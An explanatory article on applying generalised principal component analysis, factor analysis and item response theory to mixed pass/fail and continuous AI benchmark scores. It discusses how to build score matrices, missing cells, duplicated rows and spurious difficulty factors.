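# Generalised principal component analysis for mixed pass/fail and continuous scores: extracting shared capability factors from AI evaluation results

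## Score tables, latent factors and principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces a table of many columns with a few underlying quantities that reproduce most of it. Generalised PCA extends the method to tables whose columns hold different kinds of number. AI evaluation routinely produces such tables, because a coding task ends in a pass or a failure, a question-answering benchmark yields an accuracy, and a human grader gives a rating. Analysts apply generalised PCA to these results to look for a few capabilities that explain why some systems do well and others badly.

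Here is an invented example.

| System | Repairs a software bug | Proves a lemma | Question-answering accuracy | Summary quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

This is a score matrix, with one row per AI system and one column per task or benchmark. The first two columns hold pass/fail entries, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The last two hold continuous entries, on a graded scale. A single test question can yield either kind. For example, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of observation: the answer a language model selects, the probabilities it assigns to all the options, and the probability it assigns to the correct one.

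In the invented table, systems that do well in one column tend to do well in the others. Real results show the same pattern. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracies of 4,272 language models on 56 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. Correlations between subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. With correlations that high, the 56 accuracies for each model contain far less than 56 separate pieces of information. A latent factor is an unobserved quantity that varies between systems and affects several columns at once, and a few such factors may be enough to account for the table.

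### Ordinary PCA on the table

PCA begins with centring, which means subtracting each column's mean (here 0.50, 0.25, 0.70 and 0.60). System A's row becomes 0.50, 0.75, 0.20, 0.20: how far A stands above the average system on each task. The method then approximates every entry by the column mean plus a short sum of products,

$$x_{ij} \approx \mu_j + f_{i1}a_{j1} + \dots + f_{iK}a_{jK},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the result of system $i$ on task $j$ and $\mu_j$ is the mean of column $j$. The number $f_{ik}$ is a factor score, the position of system $i$ on factor $k$. The number $a_{jk}$ is a loading, which measures how strongly column $j$ responds to that factor. The rank $K$ is the number of factors.

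PCA chooses the scores and loadings that minimise the total squared error over the table. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, computes them directly. For the invented table and $K=1$, it gives A, B, C and D factor scores of 0.90, 0.25, −0.54 and −0.61, and gives the four columns loadings of 0.75, 0.58, 0.25 and 0.20. PCA approximates D's question-answering accuracy as the column mean plus D's score times the column's loading: 0.70 − 0.61 × 0.25 ≈ 0.55. The true entry is 0.50. This one factor accounts for 80% of the squared variation around the column means. The approximation uses twelve numbers (four means, four scores and four loadings) in place of sixteen. This reduction is small, but it grows quickly with the size of the table.

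### Equal noise, and what factor analysis does instead

Nothing so far involves probability. Collins, Dasgupta and Schapire, in *A Generalization of Principal Component Analysis to the Exponential Family*, the 2001 paper that introduced exponential-family PCA, start from a reading of ordinary PCA that does. Suppose each system has a true score $m_{ij}$ on each task, that the true scores obey the low-rank formula exactly, and that every observed entry is the true score plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The likelihood of a set of parameters is the probability, or probability density, that they assign to the data actually observed. For one entry with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the negative logarithm of the likelihood is

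$$\frac{(x_{ij}-m_{ij})^2}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

We then sum this over the table. If $\sigma^2$ is the same everywhere, the second term is a constant and the first is the total squared error times a fixed number, so the parameters with the highest likelihood are the ones with the smallest squared error.

The condition that $\sigma^2$ is the same in every column matters because noise variance depends on units. If the evaluator in the example had recorded summary quality from 0 to 100, the systems' performance would be unchanged, but that column's squared variation would be 10,000 times larger. The first component would then account for more than 99% of the total while reflecting almost nothing except summary quality. Analysts usually respond by dividing each column by its standard deviation. Arai (2025), in *Identifiable factor analysis for mixed continuous and binary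 variables*, regards the dependence on scale as undesirable in itself, and notes that standardising meets the equal-noise assumption only approximately.

Factor analysis, which goes back to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on human intelligence, uses the same sum of products but drops this assumption and gives each column its own noise variance. Tipping and Bishop, in *Probabilistic principal component analysis*, explain that the factors then have to account only for the correlations between columns, because variation peculiar to one column goes into that column's noise. PCA doesn't separate the two, so a benchmark with a lot of idiosyncratic variation has more influence on the leading component. In factor analysis, changing a column's units only rescales its loading and noise together. The two methods generally find different factors, but maximum likelihood gives the principal components when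 the noise variances are equal.

Because of this extra freedom, factor analysis has no closed-form solution, and the factors in a two-factor fit need not include the one from the single-factor fit, whereas principal components can be found one at a time. The estimated noise of a column can also shrink to nearly zero, which makes some factor scores extreme. Arai suspects that this instability is why people use factor analysis less than PCA, even though PCA's assumption is odder.

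### Natural parameters and link functions

Gaussian noise around a true score poorly describes an entry that can only be 0 or 1. The obvious alternative is a Bernoulli distribution, in which the system passes with probability $p$ and fails with probability $1-p$. But the low-rank formula can't be used for $p$ directly, because a sum of scores times loadings can take any value and a probability must be between 0 and 1.

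The way round this is to let the factors add up on another scale. Many common distributions, the Gaussian and the Bernoulli among them, belong to the exponential family, whose members all have the form

$$P(y\mid\theta) = h(y)\,\exp\{y\theta - G(\theta)\}.$$

Here $y$ is the observed value, $\theta$ is the natural parameter, and $h(y)$ does not depend on $\theta$. The term $G(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Its slope at $\theta$ equals the expected value of $y$, so $G$ determines the expected score for each value of $\theta$. The function that maps the expected score back to $\theta$ is called the canonical link function, though other link functions can be used.

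For a pass/fail entry, the probability of the result is $p^y(1-p)^{1-y}$, which rearranges to

$$\exp\left\{y\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log(1-p)\right\}.$$

The natural parameter is the coefficient of $y$, here $\theta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds of passing. The function $G(\theta)=\log(1+e^\theta)$ has slope $e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$, which is $p$. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and a value of 0 means a probability of 0.5. An increase of one unit raises the probability of passing from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.95 only to 0.98, so a given gain on a factor raises that probability most on tasks that a system passes about half the time.

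For a Gaussian score with unit variance, expanding the square in $\exp\{-(y-\mu)^2/2\}$ gives an exponent of $y\mu-\mu^2/2$ plus a term in $y$ alone. The natural parameter $\theta$ is therefore the mean $\mu$, $G(\theta)=\theta^2/2$, and the link function is the identity. For a general variance $\phi$, called the dispersion, $y\theta-G(\theta)$ is divided by $\phi$, so a larger $\phi$ gives a continuous entry less weight in the fit.

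Generalised PCA puts the low-rank structure on the natural parameters:

$$\theta_{ij} = d_j + a_{j1}f_{i1} + \dots + a_{jK}f_{iK}.$$

The intercept $d_j$ takes the place of the column mean. Each column can have its own distribution, such as Bernoulli for the bug repair and Gaussian for the summary rating, but all columns share the same factor scores. If every column is Gaussian with equal variance, the model reduces to ordinary PCA. When the columns are pass/fail, by contrast, Collins and colleagues show that a straight line of natural parameters becomes a curve in the space of expected scores.

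### One factor with pass/fail columns: item response theory

Psychologists and educational testers had reached the same place from another direction. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models for test results in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and on properties of the question, or item. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies its two-parameter version to language models, counting a safe response to a prompt as a correct answer. With $f_i$ for the ability of system $i$, the model is

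$$P(y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\{-a_j(f_i-b_j)\}}.$$

The parameter $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of passing is one half, and $a_j$ is its discrimination. If an item has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2, systems with abilities of −0.5 and 1.5 pass with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. If the discrimination is only 0.5, those probabilities become 0.38 and 0.62, so the item's result is much weaker evidence of which system is more able.

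Taking the log-odds of both sides shows that this is generalised PCA. The result is $a_j(f_i-b_j)=a_jf_i-a_jb_j$. Setting $d_j=-a_jb_j$ gives $d_j+a_jf_i$, the formula for the natural parameter with a single factor. Discrimination $a_j$ is the loading, ability $f_i$ is the factor score, and difficulty $b_j$ is $-d_j/a_j$. With more factors, the same formula gives the multidimensional two-parameter model, which *Determining the Number of Factors in High-dimensional Generalised Latent Factor Models* (Chen and Li, 2020) lists as the binary case of its general framework.

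Not all of IRT fits into generalised PCA, however. The three-parameter model sets a floor $c_j$ on the chance of passing, to account for lucky guesses, so the log-odds are no longer a linear function of ability. This matters for a benchmark like MMLU, where blind guessing among four options gets a quarter of the answers right. Test designers also usually require positive discriminations, because more ability should never lower the chance of passing, while generalised PCA allows loadings of either sign.

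### Fixed unknowns or random draws

There remains a choice that the formulas above leave open, and it is the main thing that separates the various versions of the model. The analyst can treat each system's factor scores as fixed unknowns and estimate them along with the loadings. This means maximising the joint likelihood, the product over all entries of the probability of each result given its own system's scores. Or the analyst can treat the scores as random draws from a population, usually a normal distribution, and average over them:

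$$L = \prod_i \int \Big\{\prod_j P(y_{ij}\mid f)\Big\}\,p(f)\,df.$$

This is the marginal likelihood. It depends on the loadings, the intercepts and the population distribution $p(f)$, but not on individual factor scores, which the analyst works out afterwards.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, think treating scores as random draws may be a more solid foundation for statistical inference than treating them as fixed. They add that the two likelihoods converge, in a certain sense, as the numbers of test-takers and items both grow. Fixed scores are riskier in small tables. Landgraf and Lee (2015), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Binary Data through the Projection of Natural Parameters*, warn that overfitting is easy because every new system adds unknowns. They propose computing each system's scores from its own results with the same linear formula, so that only the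 intercepts and loadings need estimating and scoring a new system takes only a matrix multiplication.

Papers on language models differ on whether to treat abilities as random draws or fixed scores. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* treats them as draws from a standard normal distribution. Xie and colleagues (including Yunxiao Chen, who led the 2021 review) choose fixed scores for their MMLU data, because capabilities may be skewed, clustered or have several peaks. That is a good argument against assuming a normal distribution, but a weaker one against random draws, since analysts can estimate the population's shape from the data. The make-up of the sample seems a more serious problem for random draws. About 98% of the 4,272 models are community variants, mostly of a small set of closely related base models, and it is hard to say what population they would be independent draws from. Fixed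 scores avoid this question. Xie and colleagues have enough data to estimate them, with 13,232 items per model, but an analyst with a dozen benchmark columns has far less for each score.

### One model under several names

Different fields developed these methods separately and named them separately. The table gives the usual meanings.

| Name | Distribution of the columns | Factor scores |
|---|---|---|
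| Ordinary PCA | Gaussian, equal noise | Fixed unknowns |
| Factor analysis | Gaussian, own noise per column | Usually random draws |
| Exponential-family PCA | Any exponential-family member, can differ by column | Fixed unknowns |
| Logistic PCA | Bernoulli | Fixed unknowns, or computed from the row (Landgraf and Lee) |
| Generalised latent factor model | Any exponential-family member, with dispersion | Either |
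| Multidimensional two-parameter IRT | Bernoulli | Usually random draws |

Authors do not always use these terms strictly. Heinonen and Virta (2026), in *Model-based sparse mixed-type PCA*, call their method PCA although its scores are normal draws. They also use a different link for binary columns, the probit, which treats a pass as a hidden continuous score that has crossed a threshold. Arai treats exponential-family PCA as the general framework and multidimensional IRT as an instance of it, but thinks "factor analysis" is the more accurate term for the whole group. The choice of term matters little for pass/fail columns, because the variance of a Bernoulli entry is $p(1-p)$ and there is no separate noise level to set equal or leave free. The old distinction still matters for continuous columns, where the model can use one dispersion for all of them or one for each.

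"Generalized PCA" is also the name of a different method. Vidal, Ma and Sastry (2012), in *Generalized Principal Component Analysis (GPCA)*, model data that lie on several flat surfaces, such as a line and a plane in three-dimensional space, without knowing which point belongs to which surface. Their method fits polynomials that equal zero on all the surfaces and uses their derivatives to identify each surface. It does not deal with pass/fail data, and they mention the exponential-family version as a separate extension of PCA. The abbreviation is ambiguous too, since *Generative Modeling of Discrete Data Using Geometric Latent Subspaces* (2026) uses "GPCA" for the method of Collins and colleagues.

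## Building the score matrix

All the methods in the table above take a score matrix as input, but evaluation results usually come as logs of individual attempts or as averages published by developers. To build the matrix, the analyst has to decide what the rows and columns represent, what to put in each cell and how to handle cells with no result. Any of these decisions can create or hide a factor before fitting starts.

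Many of the examples below come from torch_measure, a software library and data collection from Stanford University's AIMS Lab. The accompanying textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, lists 84 benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | Systems × tasks | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported bugs in real software) | 134 × 500 | Pass/fail |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 48 × 12,257 | Pass/fail |
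| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 128 × 89 | Continuous, from a 0–100 score |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's input or output) | 38 × 800 | Share of 10 attempts that succeed |
| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 17 × 63,966 | Rating from 1 to 10 by GPT-4 |

The lab's newer catalogue, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank*, has grown to 270 benchmarks and 92.1 million responses.

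### Rows: models or whole systems

On a question-answering benchmark, a row is usually a language model. On agentic tasks, the model runs with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. The 128 rows of Terminal-Bench combine 42 models with 31 scaffolds, so many of the models appear in more than one row.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much reliability depends on whether each row is a model or a fixed pair of model and scaffold. Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. The paper calculated it by splitting the variation in pass/fail results on nine agent benchmarks into contributions from models, scaffolds, tasks and their combinations. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for the fixed pairs, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for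 the underlying models. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise model reliability on Online-Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, only from 0.148 to 0.153. Each benchmark had just two or three scaffolds, so the individual estimates are imprecise, but the gap between the two kinds of row is large.

Hardy and colleagues also found that a scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without raising its total. This is a problem for factor extraction, which groups tasks whose scores rise and fall together. A factor from a matrix of systems may therefore mostly reflect whether the scaffolds have good browser tools, and little about the models. Averaging each model over its scaffolds solves this only if all the models used the same scaffolds, which is rare. It seems safer to keep systems as rows and label each with its model and scaffold, so that the analyst can check later whether a factor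 is associated with either.

The reasoning setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering, raises the same question. Hardy and colleagues count GPT-5 at high effort and at minimal effort as different models. That is reasonable when performance differs a lot between settings, but it adds closely related rows to the matrix.

### Columns: tasks or benchmark averages

A benchmark can supply one column per task or a single column of average scores. Task columns are usually pass/fail and noisy. Averages are less noisy and much easier to obtain, but they can only reveal factors that differ between benchmarks.

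Average accuracy can hide why models score differently. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) analyses a task from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tests, in which a model must deduce which animal somebody fears. The paper extracts factors from the individual questions and groups the questions by their loadings. The groups followed the correct answer, with all 240 "sheep" questions in one group and 326 of the 332 "wolf" questions in another. Differences between models therefore came partly from a tendency to name certain animals, not only from skill at deduction, and average accuracy would have mixed the two.

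The number of factors also depends on this choice. *BenchScope* (2026) calculates an effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which scores vary, for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Six benchmark averages gave 1.66, while 43 subtask scores gave 4.5. The two results are not directly comparable because the averages covered 4,576 models and the subtasks only 188, but six columns cannot give more than six dimensions.

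Generalised PCA can analyse pass/fail and continuous columns in one matrix, so it is useful when task results are available for some benchmarks but only overall scores for others. A benchmark's overall score should not be included alongside its task results, because it repeats information already in the matrix.

### What each cell records

Pass/fail entries are the simplest. If a system attempts a task several times, the result is the number of successes out of $n$ attempts. Partial credit gives a fraction, as in ProgramBench, which records how many behavioural tests a reconstructed program passes. A token probability, the probability that a model assigns to a piece of text such as the correct answer, also lies between 0 and 1. Other scores have no natural limits, such as the net income that CoffeeBench records for AI agents managing a simulated coffee roaster for 90 days.

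The direction of each score also needs checking. LLMail-Inject records whether an attack on an email agent succeeded, so a 1 is bad for the agent. Leaving such a column unreversed does not worsen the fit, but its loading will have the opposite sign from the rest, and a reader may mistake this for a trade-off between safety and capability.

The same benchmark often comes in more than one format. The 84 benchmarks in torch_measure correspond to 120 datasets, and thirteen come in exactly two versions, one binary and one continuous. CRUXEval has six versions. MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, has four: continuous, binary, above or below the median, and raw competition scores. Terminal-Bench has changed format between releases. The textbook lists continuous scores for 128 systems, while the newer release on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Terminal-Bench* page has scores of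 0 or 1 for 192 systems.

Converting a continuous score to pass/fail can destroy most of the information. The conversion function in torch_measure's *Data Utilities* has a default threshold of 0.5, so 0.50 and 1.00 both become passes, while 0.49 becomes a fail. ALE-Bench is a set of optimisation contests in which better solutions earn more points, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench* release keeps only whether the judge accepted each solution. The top four models have acceptance rates of 1, 1, 0.995 and 0.995, so this version cannot be used to separate them, although their contest scores might. The continuous version is usually the better choice, except when partial credit has little practical meaning, as when a patch passes nine tests out of ten but still breaks the program.

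### Successes and attempts, not a bare rate

A success rate does not show how many attempts it came from. One success in two attempts and 50 in 100 both give 0.5, but the standard error is 0.35 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The number of attempts matters just as much at the extremes. Three successes in three attempts and 30 in 30 both give 1.0, but a system with a 90% chance of passing each attempt would achieve the first with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.04.

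Keeping the counts costs nothing in the model. If attempts are independent and $s$ of $n$ succeed, the log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$s\theta - n\log(1+e^\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the log-odds of passing, as before. For $n=1$ this is the Bernoulli case, and a cell with more attempts automatically has more influence on the fit. With only the rate, the analyst has to treat all cells as equally precise or guess $n$.

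The counts are easy to lose by accident, because torch_measure averages over repeated trials and over test conditions, such as different prompts, when it turns a log of attempts into a matrix. This makes no difference for SWE-bench Verified, because Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page shows 67,000 responses, one for each of the 134 × 500 cells. But the newer Terminal-Bench release has 80,924 responses for 17,088 cells, or about 4.7 per cell, under 161 conditions. An analyst should compute successes and attempts from the original log, and combine only attempts made under the same conditions.

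### Why cells are missing

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Cells are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with the systems, the tasks or the results, as when a server times out. They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on information the analyst has. They are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the unseen results. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates an extreme version of this by deleting every failure from certain columns, leaving only passes.

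Much of the missingness in AI results follows from the design of the evaluation. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems from programming contests. Its matrix in torch_measure has 72 models and 1,055 problems but is only 88.8% full, because the older models took an earlier set of 713 or 880 problems. The release date determines which problems an older model took, and its unseen results play no part. Stanford AIMS Lab's claim that this pattern violates the missing-at-random assumption, since newer models tend to be more capable, therefore seems too strong. If the analyst estimates a fixed score for each model and fits only the observed cells, the gaps introduce no bias of their own. If the analyst treats the scores as random draws, the population mean should depend on release date, because otherwise the analysis omits information about ability that the gaps contain.

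Filling in missing scores can cause problems. In the invented example below, two older and two newer systems took two older batches of problems, but only the newer systems took two newer batches. A is as good as C, and B is as good as D, so ability is unrelated to release date. The last three columns give each system's score on the first factor from ordinary PCA.

| System | Accuracy, older batches | Accuracy, newer batches | Score, complete data | Score, gaps set to 0 | Score, gaps set to column mean |
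|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (older) | 0.40 | Missing (would be 0.40) | −0.40 | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| B (older) | 0.80 | Missing (would be 0.80) | 0.40 | −0.34 | 0.24 |
| C (newer) | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.06 | −0.39 |
| D (newer) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.39 |

If gaps count as failures, the first factor mostly reflects release date. It accounts for 77% of the variation and ranks both newer systems above both older ones, although B is twice as accurate as C. Filling the gaps with column means distorts the result less, but it pulls the older systems towards the middle and creates a second factor, with 13% of the variation, where the complete data have only one. When newer systems really are better, column means also overstate the older systems' scores, because only newer systems contribute to the mean of a new column. In this example, a one-factor fit to the observed cells alone recovers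 the right answer.

Using only observed cells has a similar advantage on real data. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Only 10.3% of the cells were full, compared with 23.3% in BenchPress, a matrix of 84 models by 133 benchmarks. They then predicted how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the fit. A single factor fitted to observed cells had an average rank correlation of 0.779 with the true rankings, compared with 0.652 for the first principal component after filling gaps with means.

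Ignoring the empty cells does not fully solve the problem, because loadings for new problems still rest on newer models alone. Newer models can also lack scores on older benchmarks. The evaluation company Vals AI reports in *LiveCodeBench* (2026) that it no longer runs that benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. When new benchmarks replace old ones, only models tested on both connect the two periods. Without such models, the data would not be enough to place old and new systems on the same scale.

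Selective reporting is worse, because a developer that expects a poor score may leave the benchmark out, and the gaps can then depend on the missing scores. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tries to correct for this with a standard economic model that estimates reporting and performance together. The correction failed in 8 of 13 fits, where the estimated correlation between reporting and performance reached its limit of plus or minus 1. Other estimates had opposite signs for different tasks. The paper concludes that a correction needs a variable that affects whether a developer reports a score but not the score itself, and suggests dataset release dates or conference page limits. Until someone finds one that works, a smaller matrix in which one evaluator ran every system seems better than a larger one assembled from announcements.

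### Near-duplicate columns and rows

Copying a column can create a spurious factor. If ten uncorrelated columns each have a variance of 1, no principal component stands out. Adding two more copies of one column produces a component with a variance of 3 that reflects only that benchmark. Factor analysis has the same weakness. It treats variation unique to one column as noise, but copies share that variation, so the model needs a factor to explain the correlation between them.

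Mixed tables make it easy to count the same evidence twice, because binary and continuous scores can look like separate sources. The binary and continuous versions of CRUXEval score the same answers, so including both would produce a factor specific to CRUXEval. Benchmarks that share questions cause a milder form of the problem. *BenchScope* reports a rank correlation of 0.96 between MMLU-Pro and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but a high correlation doesn't prove duplication, since two benchmarks may require the same ability. To tell the cases apart, the analyst has to check where the questions came from and whether the columns share individual responses.

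Lin and Lin tested the effect of duplicates by adding copies of existing benchmarks with identical scores. With equal weights, models moved by 1.95 places on average in the overall ranking. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions cut this to 0.63. Neither shift is large among 354 configurations, but the ranking measured one general ability. Duplicates can distort smaller factors more easily, because those factors may depend on only a few columns.

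Duplicate rows make one model family's peculiarities look like a general pattern. Suppose one system in 100 scores $d$ points higher than the other 99 on some group of tasks. This difference adds $0.99d^2$ to the sum of squared deviations from the mean in each of those columns. If 30 of the 100 rows are versions of that system, they add $21d^2$, and the family's peculiarity may become a leading factor. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) describe this problem on the Open LLM Leaderboard in *AI Cartography*. Many of the leaderboard's more than 4,000 entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. They warn that such entries exaggerate the precision of estimates and bias the structure towards the dominant families.

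Models fine-tuned from the same base can look more or less similar depending on the measure. In one family of fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models, *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.90 across all questions pooled together, but 0.46 for the score that determines the ranking. The higher figure may partly reflect questions that are easy or hard for every model. Fine-tuned versions are therefore not exact copies, and deleting them all would discard some information. One check is to fit the matrix once with every row and again with one row per base model. If a factor disappears in the second fit, it probably describes a family of models rather than an ability that varies across all models.

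## What goes wrong when ordinary PCA is run on pass/fail columns

Ordinary PCA on pass/fail columns can produce a spurious factor even when the score matrix has no gaps or duplicates. Suppose ten systems differ in only one ability. Two tasks are so easy that every system except the weakest passes them, and two are so hard that only the strongest passes them. The last two columns of the table give each system's scores on the principal components, computed after dividing each task column by its standard deviation.

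| Systems | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest (1 system) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3.33 | −2.67 |
| Middle (8 systems) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Weakest (1 system) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −3.33 | −2.67 |

The two easy columns are identical, so their correlation is 1, and the same is true of the two hard columns. The correlation between an easy and a hard column is much lower. The pass rates are 0.9 and 0.1, one system in ten passes both tasks, and each column has a variance of 0.09, which gives

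$$\frac{0.1-0.9\times0.1}{0.09}=0.111.$$

The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are the variances of the component scores, and they sum to the number of columns. Here they are 2.222, 1.778, 0 and 0. The first component accounts for 56% of the variance and has equal loadings on all four tasks. The second accounts for the other 44% and has positive loadings on the easy tasks and negative loadings on the hard ones. An analyst could easily report two capabilities of similar importance, although the systems differ in only one.

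The strongest and weakest systems have the same score on the second component, and the middle systems have a higher one, so the component is a curved function of ability. Differences in ability affect results on the easy tasks only at the bottom of the range and on the hard tasks only at the top. PCA approximates each column by a linear function of the factor scores, and these two patterns can't both be linear in a single factor, so PCA needs a second one. On the log-odds scale, one factor is enough. If the abilities $f$ are −1, 0 and 1, and the log-odds of passing are $a(f+0.5)$ for an easy task and $a(f-0.5)$ for a hard one, a large enough $a$ reproduces all forty results as closely as desired.

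Other pass rates cause the same problem to a lesser degree. If two tasks have pass rates $p$ and $q$, with $p$ the higher, their correlation cannot exceed

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}}.$$

The correlation between two pass/fail tasks is highest, for given pass rates, when every system that passes the harder task also passes the easier one. This maximum is 0.67 for pass rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.33 for pass rates of 0.9 and 0.5. It equals 1 only if the pass rates are equal.

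### Difficulty factors in psychology

Psychologists call a factor that separates easy from hard items a difficulty factor. Hattie, in *Methodology Review*, traces the problem back to Spearman in 1927. A well-known case is J. P. Guilford's 1941 analysis of a ten-part pitch-discrimination test, in which the differences in pitch ranged from 30 cycles per second down to 0.5. Guilford found three factors. Loadings on the largest fell steadily as the parts became harder, while loadings on the other two were highest at differences of 2 to 5 and 5 to 12 cycles. Guilford could not explain the factors but accepted them as distinct abilities. Bond (1994), in *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?*, finds it hard to believe in three hearing abilities within such a narrow range.

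Ferguson (1941) gave a better explanation the same year in *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty*: the maximum correlation between two items falls as their difficulties move apart, and these differences in difficulty show up as additional factors. Wherry and Gaylord (1944), in *Factor Pattern of Test Items and Tests*, blamed the choice of correlation coefficient and recommended replacing the ordinary correlation with the tetrachoric correlation, described below, in all factor analysis.

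McDonald thought in *Nonlinear Factor Analysis* (1967) that this had turned attention from the model to a search for the best-behaved coefficient. In McDonald's account, difficulty factors result from curved relationships between ability and performance, as in the ten-system example. Simulations that McDonald published with Ahlawat in 1974 supported this. Hattie reports that they produced no spurious factors when the relationships were linear, and that curvature could create a factor unrelated to difficulty. They also showed that a factor related to difficulty need not be spurious. This matters for AI results because hard tasks may require something that easy ones don't, such as keeping track of a long plan.

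Two 1958 studies, one by Dingman and one by Comrey and Levonian, compared ordinary and tetrachoric correlations on real tests and found no sign that the ordinary ones produced extra difficulty factors. McDonald replied that the theory assumed a perfect scale, on which anyone who passes an item also passes every easier one, and that the data in these studies may have been far from one. The ten-system example is a perfect scale, so it is close to the worst case. In real evaluations, weaker systems sometimes pass tasks that stronger ones fail, so the artefact should be smaller.

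### Turning continuous scores into passes and failures

Converting the continuous columns of a mixed table to pass/fail, so that every column has the same format, loses information even under ideal conditions. Take a Gaussian score with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its Fisher information about the mean, a measure of how precisely the data determine a parameter, is $1/\sigma^2$. If the analyst records only whether the score exceeds a threshold $t$, the information becomes

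$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\Phi(z)\{1-\Phi(z)\}}, \qquad z=\frac{\mu-t}{\sigma},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With a threshold at the median, $z=0$ and the second fraction is $2/\pi$, or about 64%. A hundred thresholded scores are then worth 64 of the originals. The median is the best place for the threshold: one standard deviation away, only 44% of the information remains, and two standard deviations away, 13%.

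Thresholds can also create a difficulty factor that the continuous scores did not have. Suppose scores on two benchmarks are perfectly correlated. If 90% of systems pass the threshold on one benchmark and 10% on the other, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.111, as in the ten-system example. A fixed threshold such as 0.5 makes this more likely, because it may be easy to reach on one benchmark and nearly impossible on another. Splitting each column at its own median avoids unequal pass rates, but it still reduces a correlation of 0.80 between Gaussian scores to 0.59.

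### Logit and probit transforms

The analyst can instead map scores between 0 and 1 to an unbounded scale and run ordinary PCA on the result. The logit transform replaces an accuracy with its log-odds. The probit transform replaces it with the point on a standard normal distribution where the proportion below equals the accuracy.

Converting scores to log-odds before running PCA often helps when each score is an average over many questions. An increase from 0.50 to 0.55 and one from 0.94 to 0.99 are equal gains in accuracy, but the second eliminates five sixths of the errors. In log-odds, the gains are 0.20 and 1.84. Stretching the ends of the scale this way tends to straighten the relationship between ability and score, so PCA has less curvature to represent as a separate factor. But it also magnifies noise. With 100 questions, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.2 at an accuracy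 of 0.50 and about 1.0 at 0.99, and ordinary PCA treats the two scores as equally reliable. The choice of transform can therefore affect how many factors seem to be present.

The transforms are useless for single pass/fail entries, because the log-odds of 1 and 0 are plus and minus infinity. Landgraf and Lee's version of logistic PCA replaces these infinities with a large number $m$ and its negative. That substitution would not help ordinary PCA, because a column of $m$ and $-m$ has exactly the same correlations with other columns as the original ones and zeros. The second component in the ten-system example would still account for 44% of the variance. Landgraf and Lee's method differs from ordinary PCA because it also replaces squared error with the Bernoulli likelihood.

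### Tetrachoric correlations

Tetrachoric correlation, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1900, keeps the pass/fail entries but changes the measure of association. It assumes that each column has a hidden score with a standard normal distribution, and that a system passes if its hidden score is above the column's threshold. It then estimates the correlation between two columns' hidden scores.

To calculate a tetrachoric correlation, the analyst first sets a threshold on each task's hidden score to match the task's pass rate, such as −1.28 for a task that 90% of systems pass. The analyst then finds the correlation at which both hidden scores would exceed their thresholds as often as systems pass both tasks. If half the systems pass each task and 40% pass both, the ordinary correlation is 0.60 and the tetrachoric correlation is 0.81. *Comparative Accuracy of Five Indices of Dimensionality of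 Binary Items* describes principal components of tetrachoric correlations as the standard way to test whether binary items measure one thing.

In the ten-system example, all the tetrachoric correlations are 1 and the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so there is a single factor. This is correct, but the data could hardly have produced any other result. One system fails the easy tasks and one passes the hard tasks. The tetrachoric correlation between an easy and a hard task can only be 1, if these are different systems, or −1, if they are the same system. Even if success on the easy tasks were unrelated to success on the hard ones, the estimate would be 1 nine times out of ten. Estimates from larger tables are less extreme, but a task that almost all systems pass or almost all fail still provides little information about its correlation with other tasks.

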